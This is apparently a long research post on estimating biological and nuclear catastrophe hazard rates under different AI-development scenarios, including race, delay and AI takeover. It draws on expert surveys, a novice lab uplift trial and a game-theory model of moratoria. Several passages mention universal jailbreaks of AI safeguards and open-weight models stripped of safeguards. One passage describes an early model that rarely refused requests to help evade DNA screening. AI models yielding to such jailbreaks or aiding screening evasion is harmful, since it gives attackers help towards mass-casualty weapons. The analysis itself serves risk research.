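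*AI 2027* describes great-power tension in detail, with China stealing the American model and staying only months behind, but it mostly leaves out ordinary terrorists' access to biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the scenario as agnostic about whether an early bioterrorist might get a small boost from AI. The post adds that AI hacking may force governments to regulate before AI can produce bioweapons, which would be a gain in state capacity. *AI 2027* also lists war, a deal or effective surrender as the ways a race can end, but neither of its two endings includes the war, which is the branch a funder of nuclear work needs most.

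Forethought's three dates for fully automated AI research are mutually exclusive if each date stands for a range of years. If the date is 2027, governments have adopted little AI and no binding treaty exists. If it is 2035, AI at today's level has had years to spread, which may have raised biological risk but also left institutions better prepared. If it is 2045, China is about as likely as the United States to lead. The note doesn't separate the possible causes of a late date, so a delay until 2045 caused by a treaty and one caused by a war over Taiwan fall into the same scenario.

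### A takeover needs a path

Race and delay describe how AI develops, and either one, or something calmer, can end in takeover. The risk of nuclear war in a world heading for takeover depends on which path it follows in the years before, so nobody can estimate the hazard rate in the takeover scenario without first specifying that path.

In "Take-off", for example, terrorists use an open-weight model in 2029 to help engineer a virus. They get the DNA made at a laboratory that doesn't screen orders and release the virus at an international airport. Cancelled flights and a strict lockdown stop the outbreak. AI systems seize control in 2032 in one ending and remain mostly benign in the other. The endings only separate in 2030, so the biological danger in 2029 is the same in both.

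*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race makes both war and loss of control more likely. If so, most worlds where AI takes over will have gone through a race. Suppose a race has a 70% probability and leads to takeover 40% of the time, while delay has a 30% probability and leads to takeover 10% of the time. Then 90% of takeover worlds go through a race, compared with 61% of worlds where humans keep control.

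If the nuclear hazard rate were twice as high in a race as in a delay, the average rate would be only 18% higher in takeover worlds than in controlled ones, because either path can lead to either outcome. A doubling between paths could not produce the threefold gaps between good worlds and takeover worlds in the earlier examples. Those gaps would require a larger difference between paths, or some cause that affects both hazard and takeover within the same path, such as general carelessness.

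Anything an AI system does to take over is counted as part of the takeover, not under the other hazards. For example, including the bioweapon from *AI 2027* in the biological hazard rate as well would count the same deaths twice.

### Leaving the catastrophe out of the definition

Suppose 20% of possible worlds are heading for AI takeover in 15 years, and each of these worlds has a 1% chance per year of a nuclear war severe enough to prevent it. War prevents takeover in about 14% of them, so AI actually takes over in only 17.2% of possible worlds. If the modeller defines the scenario as "worlds in which AI takes over", the definition excludes every world where such a war happened first, so the hazard rate for these wars before takeover is zero by definition.

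The scenario should therefore contain the worlds that would end in takeover if no other catastrophe came first. Questions to forecasters should include the same condition. In this example, a forecaster asked "How likely is an AI takeover?" should answer 17.2%, but the model needs the 20% chance of takeover if no other catastrophe comes first.

A scenario's description can also include the hazard itself. The Centre for Future Generations counts guardrails as sufficient if they prevent misuse that kills more than a million people, does over $100 billion of damage, or shifts election results by more than 3%. A scenario in which guardrails fail by that standard may already contain the catastrophe whose rate the modeller wants to estimate. Defining the scenario by what people can download and how much it helps them is safer.

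Wars need a similar dividing line. A conventional war over Taiwan that delays AI can be part of a delay scenario, where it raises the nuclear hazard rate, but a nuclear exchange that grows out of that war is the hazard itself. One ending of "Arms race" stops just short of a nuclear exchange, with China and the United States bombing each other's data centres and Washington threatening to treat the next attack as a nuclear first strike.

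### Delays with different causes

The Government Office for Science has two scenarios in which AI progress slows after 2028, and both score 1 for capability. Progress slows in "Slow Burn" because of limited computing power, limited data and the shortcomings of current designs, and in "Open Frontier" because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. "Slow Burn" scores 3 for cooperation and 4 for security, while "Open Frontier" scores 2 for both. The chip shortage that slows progress in "Open Frontier" also pushes businesses towards cheaper open-weight models, which are harder to monitor and easy to strip of safeguards.

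The agreements also differ. In one ending of "Diplomacy", a treaty signed in 2031 introduces licences, audits and on-site inspections. In the other ending, the United States and China restrict public releases but continue to develop AI internally, and neither can verify what the other is doing. Some American officials come to believe that military AI could soon decide a conflict over Taiwan. The pause in the second ending of "Arms race" is even tenser and follows a blockade of Taiwan and a nuclear standoff.

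A model therefore needs at least three delay scenarios: one caused by a verified agreement, one by technical limits, and one by war or economic disruption. An unverified truce is closer to the disruption case in its level of tension. Domestic regulation could resemble the technical case if all the leading countries regulate, but if only one does, its rival may see a chance to overtake.

A technical delay would also start from a high level of capability, so slow progress from here would not make AI useless to a bioterrorist. In the "Plateau" scenario, models still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, but real models are already better than that. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from 4 minutes of work in March 2024 to 12 hours by February 2026. Even in the "Slow Burn" scenario, AI writes nearly all code by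 2030 and outperforms experts in cybersecurity.

### When rivals might agree to stop

The usual objection to a moratorium is that each state gains by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that is true. In the model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, compared with zero for a state that wins after pausing.

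A safe win is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so a loser gets nothing if W is 1. Loss of control costs both states C, which can be larger than 1. For two evenly matched states with W at 1 and fairly little uncertainty about the outcome, racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas then give three ranges:

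- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is clearly ahead, there can be a fourth outcome, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if W is 0.7, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if uncertainty doubles, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. So an agreement is most plausible when leaders take loss of control seriously, expect to live tolerably well after losing, and doubt that a sprint would win. Between the two thresholds, they also have to trust each other.

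Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the new government safety institutes. But much of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and the Government Office for Science notes that American policy has since shifted from safety towards growth. Roussel and colleagues also say that there currently appears to be limited room for a moratorium, and that self-interest may not be enough without a way to verify compliance.

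The model's assumptions also favor pausing. A pause removes the entire risk and one of the states still gets superintelligence eventually, whereas a real moratorium might only postpone the danger. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Despite these limitations, the paper is a reason to assign a cooperative delay more than a token probability.

It is also relevant to the hazard rates, although the model doesn't include war. W partly reflects hostility between the states, so states that fear each other less can agree more easily, and they probably had a lower risk of nuclear war to begin with. Comparing worlds with and without a treaty would then overstate how much the treaty reduces that risk. But a high enough C can lead even bitter enemies to pause, so a moratorium doesn't guarantee low tension.

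### Drivers in each scenario

The directions in the table are relative to late 2026. Much of the reasoning on tension comes from Rendall and colleagues, who argue that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win a war, and that automation leaves less time to think in a crisis. They also accept that AI could reduce misperception and help monitor arms control. These benefits are more likely to matter outside a race.

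| Scenario | Access to biological weapons | Great-power tension | State capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, humans keep control | Up: capable models arrive before safeguards, though secrecy may keep the best ones private | Up: each side fears being overtaken | Unclear: better tools, but little time to adopt them |
| Early AI without a race | Up, then possibly down: capability grows fast, but shared standards can follow | Flat or down: less fear of losing, better monitoring | Up: growth and AI tools, if institutions keep pace |
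| Delay by verified agreement | Up slowly, if the agreement also limits open-weight releases | Down: inspections and regular contact | Up: more time to prepare |
| Delay by technical limits | Up slowly: existing abilities spread to cheap models | Roughly flat: AI looks less decisive | Slightly up: time to adapt, unless an AI market crash drains budgets |
| Delay by war or economic disruption | Unclear: fewer chips, but more use of open models | Up, especially if the cause is a war | Down: the crisis takes money and attention |
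| Takeover after a race | Up, as in a race | Up, as in a race | Unclear at first, then down as officials defer to AI systems |

If a takeover comes after any other path, it starts from that path's row in the table. The directions are judgements, and the evidence on each hazard may change some of them.

### Splitting a scenario into phases

Some entries change direction partway through, and one rate for the whole scenario would hide this. The modeller can divide the exposure window wherever a driver changes sharply and give each phase its own rate. With two phases, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is

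(1 − h₁)^T₁ × (1 − h₂)^T₂

with a rate h and a length T for each phase.

Events make better boundaries than dates because the same event can come early in a race scenario and late in a delay scenario. Useful boundaries include the release of an open-weight model that can help a novice make a pathogen, the start of inspections under a treaty, or the point at which one state has a decisive lead. Forethought suggests that yearly risk may be unusually high just before superintelligence, then fall once AI helps prevent pandemics or broker a stable settlement between the great powers.

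Suppose an AI race lasts 15 years, with a nuclear hazard rate of 2% a year in years six to eight and 0.5% in the other twelve. The chance of war over the whole race is 11.4%, and a constant rate of 0.8%, the 15-year average, gives the same figure to one decimal place. But half of the risk falls in years six to eight. A programme that starts in year nine can therefore reduce only the remaining 3.2 percentage points of risk, while the constant rate would give 5.1. Dividing the race into phases matters most when a programme starts late or ends early.

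Sometimes a phase begins only because of a near miss. In "Take-off", governments expand wastewater monitoring and vaccine production after the airport attack. They might not have taken these measures without the attack, and with slightly worse luck the attack would have been the catastrophe. A modeller who schedules a safer phase for 2030 assumes that the attack happens and that the world survives it.

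## Setting biological hazard rates for each scenario

Researchers can test whether AI helps people with laboratory work, and they can ask experts how much that help would matter. None of the studies so far covered AI scenarios, so none gives a rate for a race or a delay. But together they give a starting rate and some idea of how much it could change if more people gained access to biological weapons.

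### The first expert survey

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" who had done well in forecasting tournaments, for its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

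The institute then asked for the same forecast assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability. The median expert's forecast rose to 1.5%, a hazard multiplier of five, if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong. The forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus.

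The experts thought safeguards could undo most of this. They considered a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza with AI's help, but AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) and the law required companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median forecast for that world was 0.4%, down from 1.25%. Safeguards therefore cut the risk by about two thirds and removed nearly nine tenths of the increase above 0.3%. A modeller could easily mistake this for a fall from 1.5%, because the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives that figure shortly before the 0.4%.

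The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. Anyone who took the conditional forecast at face value should then have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

### Testing novices in a laboratory

That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to find out whether AI's test scores translate into practical help. In the trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous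 exchanges switched off. Everyone got goals and equipment, but no instructions.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, and four in the AI group (5.2%).

There were too few successes to conclude that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each one. In a statistical model that pools the tasks, the AI group was 1.3 times as likely as the internet group to complete the core sequence, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.35. So AI in mid-2025 probably helped novices a little, and it almost certainly didn't make them five times as likely to succeed.

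For biology tasks done on a computer, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible. The AI models often did even better without the novices. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, similarly found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan.

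The institute also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link. The institute has published few details of its studies, so Active Site's trial deserves more weight for now.

### A second survey, before and after the trial

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% for the superforecasters.

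The same people estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's result and estimated the probability again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their estimates, 30 leaving them unchanged and nine raising them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

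Parry and colleagues also asked people for their forecasts if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave a different result. If 25% of the AI group succeeded and the internet group stayed at 5%, the median outbreak forecast was 0.7%. If 50% of the AI group succeeded, it was 1.3%.

### What has changed with 2026 models

No group appears to have published a completed laboratory trial with 2026 models by early December 2026. The closest work is a reanalysis of the old trial, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) carried out for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, with researchers from RAND. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks, concentrating on a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and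 colleagues found that only 29 had gone on to use materials and a method that could have worked.

Twelve people finished that task. That is 21% of 56, which suggests that poor manual skill was the main obstacle, but 41% of 29, which suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find a larger effect.

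Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, similarly argue that inexperience is weaker protection than people assume. They distinguish basic laboratory skills, which many students and amateurs learn within weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and argue that the simplest routes to misuse mostly require the basic skills. The trial counts somewhat against this, since more than nine in ten participants failed after eight weeks. But if faulty plans caused many of those failures, the result is easier to reconcile with their argument.

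Other tests of recent models cover knowledge more than action. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model evaluated scored higher than the human experts on a 100-question test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models, with no distinct jump in biological ability.

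The capability that matters has therefore probably grown since mid-2025, by an amount that no one has measured in a laboratory.

### Why the forecast stayed at 0.3%

The two surveys' estimates are hard for a modeller to reconcile. The first panel estimated 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. The second panel answered after AI had matched them, and still estimated 0.3%.

A change in the definition of an outbreak can't explain this. The second survey counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed 100,000, and it explicitly included accidents. A broader definition should have raised the forecast.

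The difference between the panels might explain some of the fivefold gap. The middle half of the second panel's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median could easily have been twice as high with a different 77 people. But the panels had a similar mix of experts and superforecasters, and experts and superforecasters gave similar answers in the first survey, so recruitment seems unlikely to explain all of it.

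Safeguards could also account for some of the gap. AISI staff needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological requests in one leading model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Perhaps the second panel pictured a 2028 in which AI could give extensive help with virology but safeguards mostly blocked it. That would resemble the scenario for which the first panel gave 0.4%, except that the first panel also assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder still describes gaps in American rules on both DNA screening and AI.

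The best explanation is probably that the conditional forecasts overstated the multiplier. In the first survey, experts gave forecasts of 1.5% if AI did well on a written test and 1.25% if half of all non-experts could actually make influenza virus, though the written test ought to be much less alarming. This ordering might be defensible, because AI as good as the top virologists might help skilled people do worse things than make influenza. But experts also raised their forecasts by about the same amount for several of the other hypothetical capabilities. They seem to have responded similarly to almost any worrying news about AI.

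Timing probably made this worse. An expert who expects AI to match top virologists on a test after 2030, but has to assume it happens in early 2026, will tend to imagine a world where AI is ahead of schedule in every respect. The forecast then reflects those other advances as well as the test score. When AI actually reached that score, novices in a laboratory were still struggling.

The arithmetic supports this reading. If p is the probability that AI passes the test in time, an expert's overall forecast must equal p × 1.5% plus (1 − p) times the forecast if AI doesn't pass. This rule holds for each expert's own answers, but not necessarily for medians across a panel. With an overall forecast of 0.3%, p can't be more than 20%, since at 20% all of the risk already comes from worlds where AI passes. If p is 10%, the forecast if AI doesn't pass is 0.17%, so passing would multiply the risk by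 nine, which is an implausibly large effect for a test score.

A modeller does better to rely on conditions that describe what people can do. Here the two surveys agree quite well. The first gives 1.25% if half of non-experts can make influenza, and the second gives 1.3% if half of novices complete the trial's core tasks. Those aren't the same achievement, but they are close enough for the agreement to be some comfort. The second survey's three medians also lie almost on a straight line:

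yearly rate ≈ 0.2% + 0.02% × s

where s is the percentage of novices who succeed with AI's help. The formula gives 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2% for success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, compared with medians of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.3%.

The 0.2% can be read as risk that has little to do with novices, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people or states. Because of this part, a fivefold improvement in novices' success only roughly doubles the forecast. The formula also converts success rates in the laboratory into hazard rates. At the top of the trial's 95% range, the AI group's success rate would be 2.35 times the internet group's 6.6%, or about 15.5%, which gives a hazard rate of 0.5%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a repeat of the trial in 2030, the median forecast for the AI group was 11%, which gives a hazard rate of 0.4%.

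This formula deserves limited trust because it rests on three medians from one panel. If respondents generally overreact to hypothetical news, the slope of 0.02% is too steep. The 0.2% may be too low, because AI could help skilled people too. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that the trial tested only novices doing established laboratory tasks, and that a study of AI helping expert teams would be much harder to run. People with some university training in biology are far fewer than novices, but each is closer to being dangerous, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests they may gain more from AI because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

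### Safeguards, open-weight models and DNA screening

People's access depends on what models can do and on who can use them for what purposes. Three things control this, and each could differ between AI scenarios.

One is the developers' own safeguards. Anthropic sells a single underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology, while organisations have to apply for the less restricted Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Arrangements like this can keep most novices away from the most dangerous help for as long as the leading developers maintain them and the safeguards hold. In every system it has tested, AISI has found a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, although the best-defended models now take much longer to break.

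Such safeguards are easy to strip from open-weight models, and the developer can't fix a weakness after release. In December 2025 AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If that gap still holds and applies to biology, then between January and May 2027 an open model will match the one Anthropic assessed in September 2026.

The lag between closed and open models matters most for delay scenarios. In a race, the best closed models keep improving, and open models follow a few months behind. If progress at the frontier stops, open models catch up, and everything the frontier models could do becomes cheap and permanently available. A delay therefore limits how dangerous the available help can become, but access to that help keeps widening after the delay begins. AISI similarly describes safeguards as a way to gain time between a capability's first appearance and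 its wide availability. A delay is useful in the same way if governments use the time to build defences.

DNA screening doesn't depend on which model an attacker used. Someone with an unprotected open-weight model may still have to order genetic material from a company, which can refuse the order, so screening is more useful when open models are common. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on several tasks that included evading such screening. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra with its full safeguards refused such requests every time, but an open model stripped of its safeguards presumably wouldn't. Screening software therefore has to keep improving, and the first panel's 0.4% may already be too optimistic about what a screening law could achieve alone.

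Governments can require screening in any scenario, but they are more likely to require it jointly under a verified agreement than during a hostile race. The first survey assumed that all major economies had such a law, because an attacker could otherwise order from a country without one.

### Short windows and careless developers

A modeller also needs to know whether biological risk is higher or lower in worlds heading for takeover, since that determines whether a pooled rate overstates or understates the value of prevention. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the risk is lower, because the dangerous window is short in those worlds.

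AI could raise biological risk even if every model refused every dangerous request, because it would still speed up biology as a whole. According to the essay, a scientist who wanted to kill everyone can't do it in 2026 because humanity doesn't yet know how. If AI fits a hundred years of progress into ten, the same scientist might be able to by 2036 just by keeping up with the field. The only complete protection the essay identifies is AI that controls all of science. People who expect AI to reach that point slowly tend to worry less about takeover, but slower progress leaves more years in which an engineered plague could appear.

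One commenter objected that the essay considers only whether AI development goes faster or slower, when developers and governments can also steer it towards defensive uses such as watching for new pathogens. Another pointed to computer security, where Anthropic gave its Mythos model to defenders first so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and saw no reason why careful release couldn't work again. A third noted that the essay assumes AI will speed up biology but not the institutions that regulate it.

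These replies weaken the claim that AI must make each year more dangerous. If defences improve as fast as pathogens do, the yearly rate could stay flat or fall. But the comparison with computer security is limited, because a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Another commenter doubted that defenders have the advantage in biology, given how little governments have invested since COVID-19. The replies also do not affect the point about the length of the window.

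There is also a case that takeover worlds have *more* biological risk. AISI found that how well a model's safeguards resist attack depends on how much effort the company put in, and has almost no relationship to how capable the model is. A developer that cuts corners on preventing misuse probably also cuts them on control, and the same carelessness then produces both models that help terrorists and models that escape. The essay concedes half of this argument when it says that at least one competitor of a careful developer will probably fail to secure its model.

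SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how this could happen. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. An early version of the model, tested with its outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them and released the model on November 17. The filters would have caught these requests anyway, so the flaw posed little risk this time. But the process took about three weeks, and a developer more afraid of its rivals could have skipped it.

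Both arguments can be right, because one is about the length of the window and the other about the yearly rate. Suppose a careful, slow path has 25 dangerous years at 0.3% a year, and a careless, fast path has five years at 0.6%. The slow path has a 7.2% chance of an epidemic and the fast path 3.0%, even though each year on the fast path is twice as dangerous. For the totals to match, the careless rate would have to be 1.5%, five times the careful one. So if the windows differ by a large factor, the essay is probably right about cumulative risk. Among races that all last about 15 years, carelessness is the main remaining difference, so the takeover worlds are more dangerous.

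### Rates for race, delay and takeover

The hazard in the table is a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The rates are averages over each scenario's exposure window. They start from a baseline of 0.3% a year, the median in both surveys before the trial results came out.

| Scenario | Central rate | Range | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, humans keep control | 0.4% | 0.3–1.2% | Capable models come early; safeguards vary between developers |
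| Delay by verified agreement | 0.2% | 0.15–0.4% | Shared limits on open-weight models; DNA screening in all major economies |
| Delay by technical limits | 0.3% | 0.2–0.7% | Existing abilities spread to open models, but defences have time to improve |
| Delay by war or economic disruption | 0.4% | 0.2–1.2% | More reliance on open models; less cooperation on screening |
| Takeover after a race | 0.5% | 0.3–1.5% | As in a race, with more careless developers |

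The baseline could reasonably be 0.2%, the second panel's final estimate. The higher figure used here accounts for the better advice from 2026 models and for further progress during the window. The baseline is a pooled rate, so the scenario-specific rates should average close to it. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier (50% for a race, 30% for a delay and 20% for a takeover) and equal weight on the three kinds of delay, the central rates average 0.39%. That is higher than either panel's median, and a modeller who trusts the panels more than the later evidence can multiply the whole column by two thirds.

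The central rates for race and takeover come from the following calculation. Suppose half of all races involve mostly careful developers and have a rate of 0.3%, while the other half involve careless ones and have a rate of 0.6%. The formula above gives these rates when 5% and 20% of novices succeed, respectively. Suppose also that 20% of careful races and 60% of careless races end in takeover. Careless races then account for three quarters of the worlds with a takeover and one third of the worlds where humans keep control. The average rate is about 0.5% in the takeover worlds and 0.4% in the others. These inputs are guesses, but the gap stays modest for most reasonable choices, as it did in the earlier nuclear example. The careful rate of 0.3% is also a sensible starting point for early AI without a race.

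The upper ends of the ranges come from the surveys. For a race, 1.2% is close to the forecasts for a world where half of novices succeed, and the 1.5% for takeover is the highest conditional forecast in the first survey. The range for a technical delay stops at 0.7%, the forecast for a fivefold improvement, because a world with stalled AI has more years to build defences against a threat that has mostly stopped changing. The 0.4% for a verified agreement is the first panel's figure with safeguards. An agreement that covers only the training of large models, and not open weights or DNA orders, belongs in the row for technical limits. The range for a disrupted world is the least certain, because no survey covered a similar scenario and a chip shortage could lower the risk as easily as a breakdown in cooperation could raise it.

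The ranges assume that the baseline is about right, which may be their largest assumption. The middle half of the second panel's estimates spanned a factor of 200, while the central rates in the table differ by a factor of 2.5 at most. An error in the baseline moves every row together, so it affects the comparison between biological and nuclear risk much more than the comparison between the race and delay scenarios. A modeller should therefore vary the baseline and the multipliers separately.

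An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also very far from an existential catastrophe. COVID-19 killed millions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, so the severity factor for this hazard must be small. At a constant rate of 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a century is 26%. To match Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, about one such epidemic in eight would have to be existential, which seems far too many for pathogens like today's. Ord's figure makes more sense if the worst possible pathogen gets much worse as biology advances, as the essay on short windows also predicts. The severity factor should then rise over time, and sooner in scenarios where AI speeds up science.

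Even with these rates, the length of the window has a large effect. The chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 5.8% over a 15-year race at 0.4% a year, and 13.9% over a 50-year technical delay at 0.3% a year. The race would need a rate of about 1% a year to match the delay, and that is within the range for the race.

Repeating Active Site's trial would be the quickest way to narrow these ranges. If a quarter of novices succeeded with 2026 models, the formula would give a rate of 0.7%. The central rates for a race and a technical delay should then both move most of the way to 0.7%, since open models would probably offer the same help within a year. The rate under a verified agreement should move less, because a novice with a good plan would still have to get an order past the screening.

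## Setting nuclear hazard rates for each scenario

Nuclear hazard rates have to be estimated from expert surveys, arguments about how states behave, and a long record of crises that ended peacefully. None of this evidence is broken down by AI scenario. But one survey measured how much particular events would change experts' forecasts, and a modeller can combine those answers with a guess about how likely each event is in each scenario.

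### What experts expected in 2024

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters. They defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median expert gave a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

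If the risk is spread evenly over the 21 years from 2024, the experts' 5% is a hazard rate of 0.24% a year, about half the 0.5% used in the earlier examples. The superforecasters' 1% is a rate of 0.048% a year, about a tenth of that 0.5%.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. People who gave high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new weapons technology and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low ones noted that there had been no nuclear attacks since 1945, and argued that killing 10 million people would take an extensive exchange aimed at major cities.

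The superforecasters' median may also depend heavily on who takes part and when. In a 2022 tournament that Williams and colleagues list among earlier surveys, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2050. That event is far worse than 10 million deaths, so it should be less likely, and the five extra years can't explain why its forecast was higher.

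A catastrophe on this scale would still usually leave humanity's prospects intact. At 0.24% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 21%. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war is 1 in 1,000. The two figures match if about one in 200 of these catastrophes is existential, which gives this hazard a severity factor of about 0.5%, rather than the 10% in the first worked example.

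The respondents also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and how their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew each event would happen. In the table, "fighting" means more than 500 deaths in a calendar year. Each multiplier is relative to the respondent's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Probability (experts) | Multiplier (experts) | Probability (superforecasters) | Multiplier (superforecasters) |
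|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Fighting between China and the United States | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

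The experts' multiplier for an invasion of Taiwan is higher than the one for fighting between China and the United States, which is odd because American forces might stay out of an invasion. Only 36 experts answered each question, and the middle half of their multipliers for an invasion ran from 1 to 5.5, so the difference is probably noise. A multiplier of about 2 for either event is as precise as the data allow.

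### What has changed since the survey

Most nuclear news since 2024 has been bad. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists the main events in a 2026 project paper. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. France plans to enlarge its arsenal, and China has tested another missile over the Pacific. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for several days, and India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan.

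A modeller shouldn't add the full effect of this deterioration to the 2024 forecasts, because the experts will already have allowed for some of it. They knew when New START was due to expire, and many of the worried ones cited weakening arms control as a reason for their forecasts.

China has also not invaded Taiwan, which is good news. If the experts' 25% was spread evenly over the years to 2030, the chance remaining in December 2026 is about 14%. Someone who always expected the danger to fall in the last few years of that period would lower the estimate less. The good and bad news have opposite effects on the risk, and neither effect seems large compared with the gap between 5% and 1%, so the 2024 medians are still a usable baseline.

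### Turning a multiplier into a scenario's risk

Suppose the overall risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is 5%, an invasion of Taiwan has a 25% chance, and an invasion would raise the risk to 10%. As with the biosecurity forecasts, the overall risk is an average over worlds with and without the event, so 5% = 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × x, and x, the risk without an invasion, is about 3.3%. The risk with an invasion is therefore twice the overall risk but three times the risk without one, and these two baselines are easy to confuse.

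The modeller then adjusts the 25% chance of an invasion for each scenario. If a race raises it to 40%, the risk in that scenario is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 3.3%, or 6.0%. If a cooperative delay lowers it to 10%, the risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 3.3%, or 4.0%. These risks are equivalent to yearly rates of about 0.29% and 0.19%.

The 40% and 10% chances of invasion are illustrative. With the unrounded multiplier of 2.3, the nuclear risk is 2.8% without an invasion, and 6.3% and 3.7% in the two scenarios. The superforecasters' medians give about 1.2% and 0.9%. A large difference in the chance of invasion therefore produces only a moderate difference in nuclear risk.

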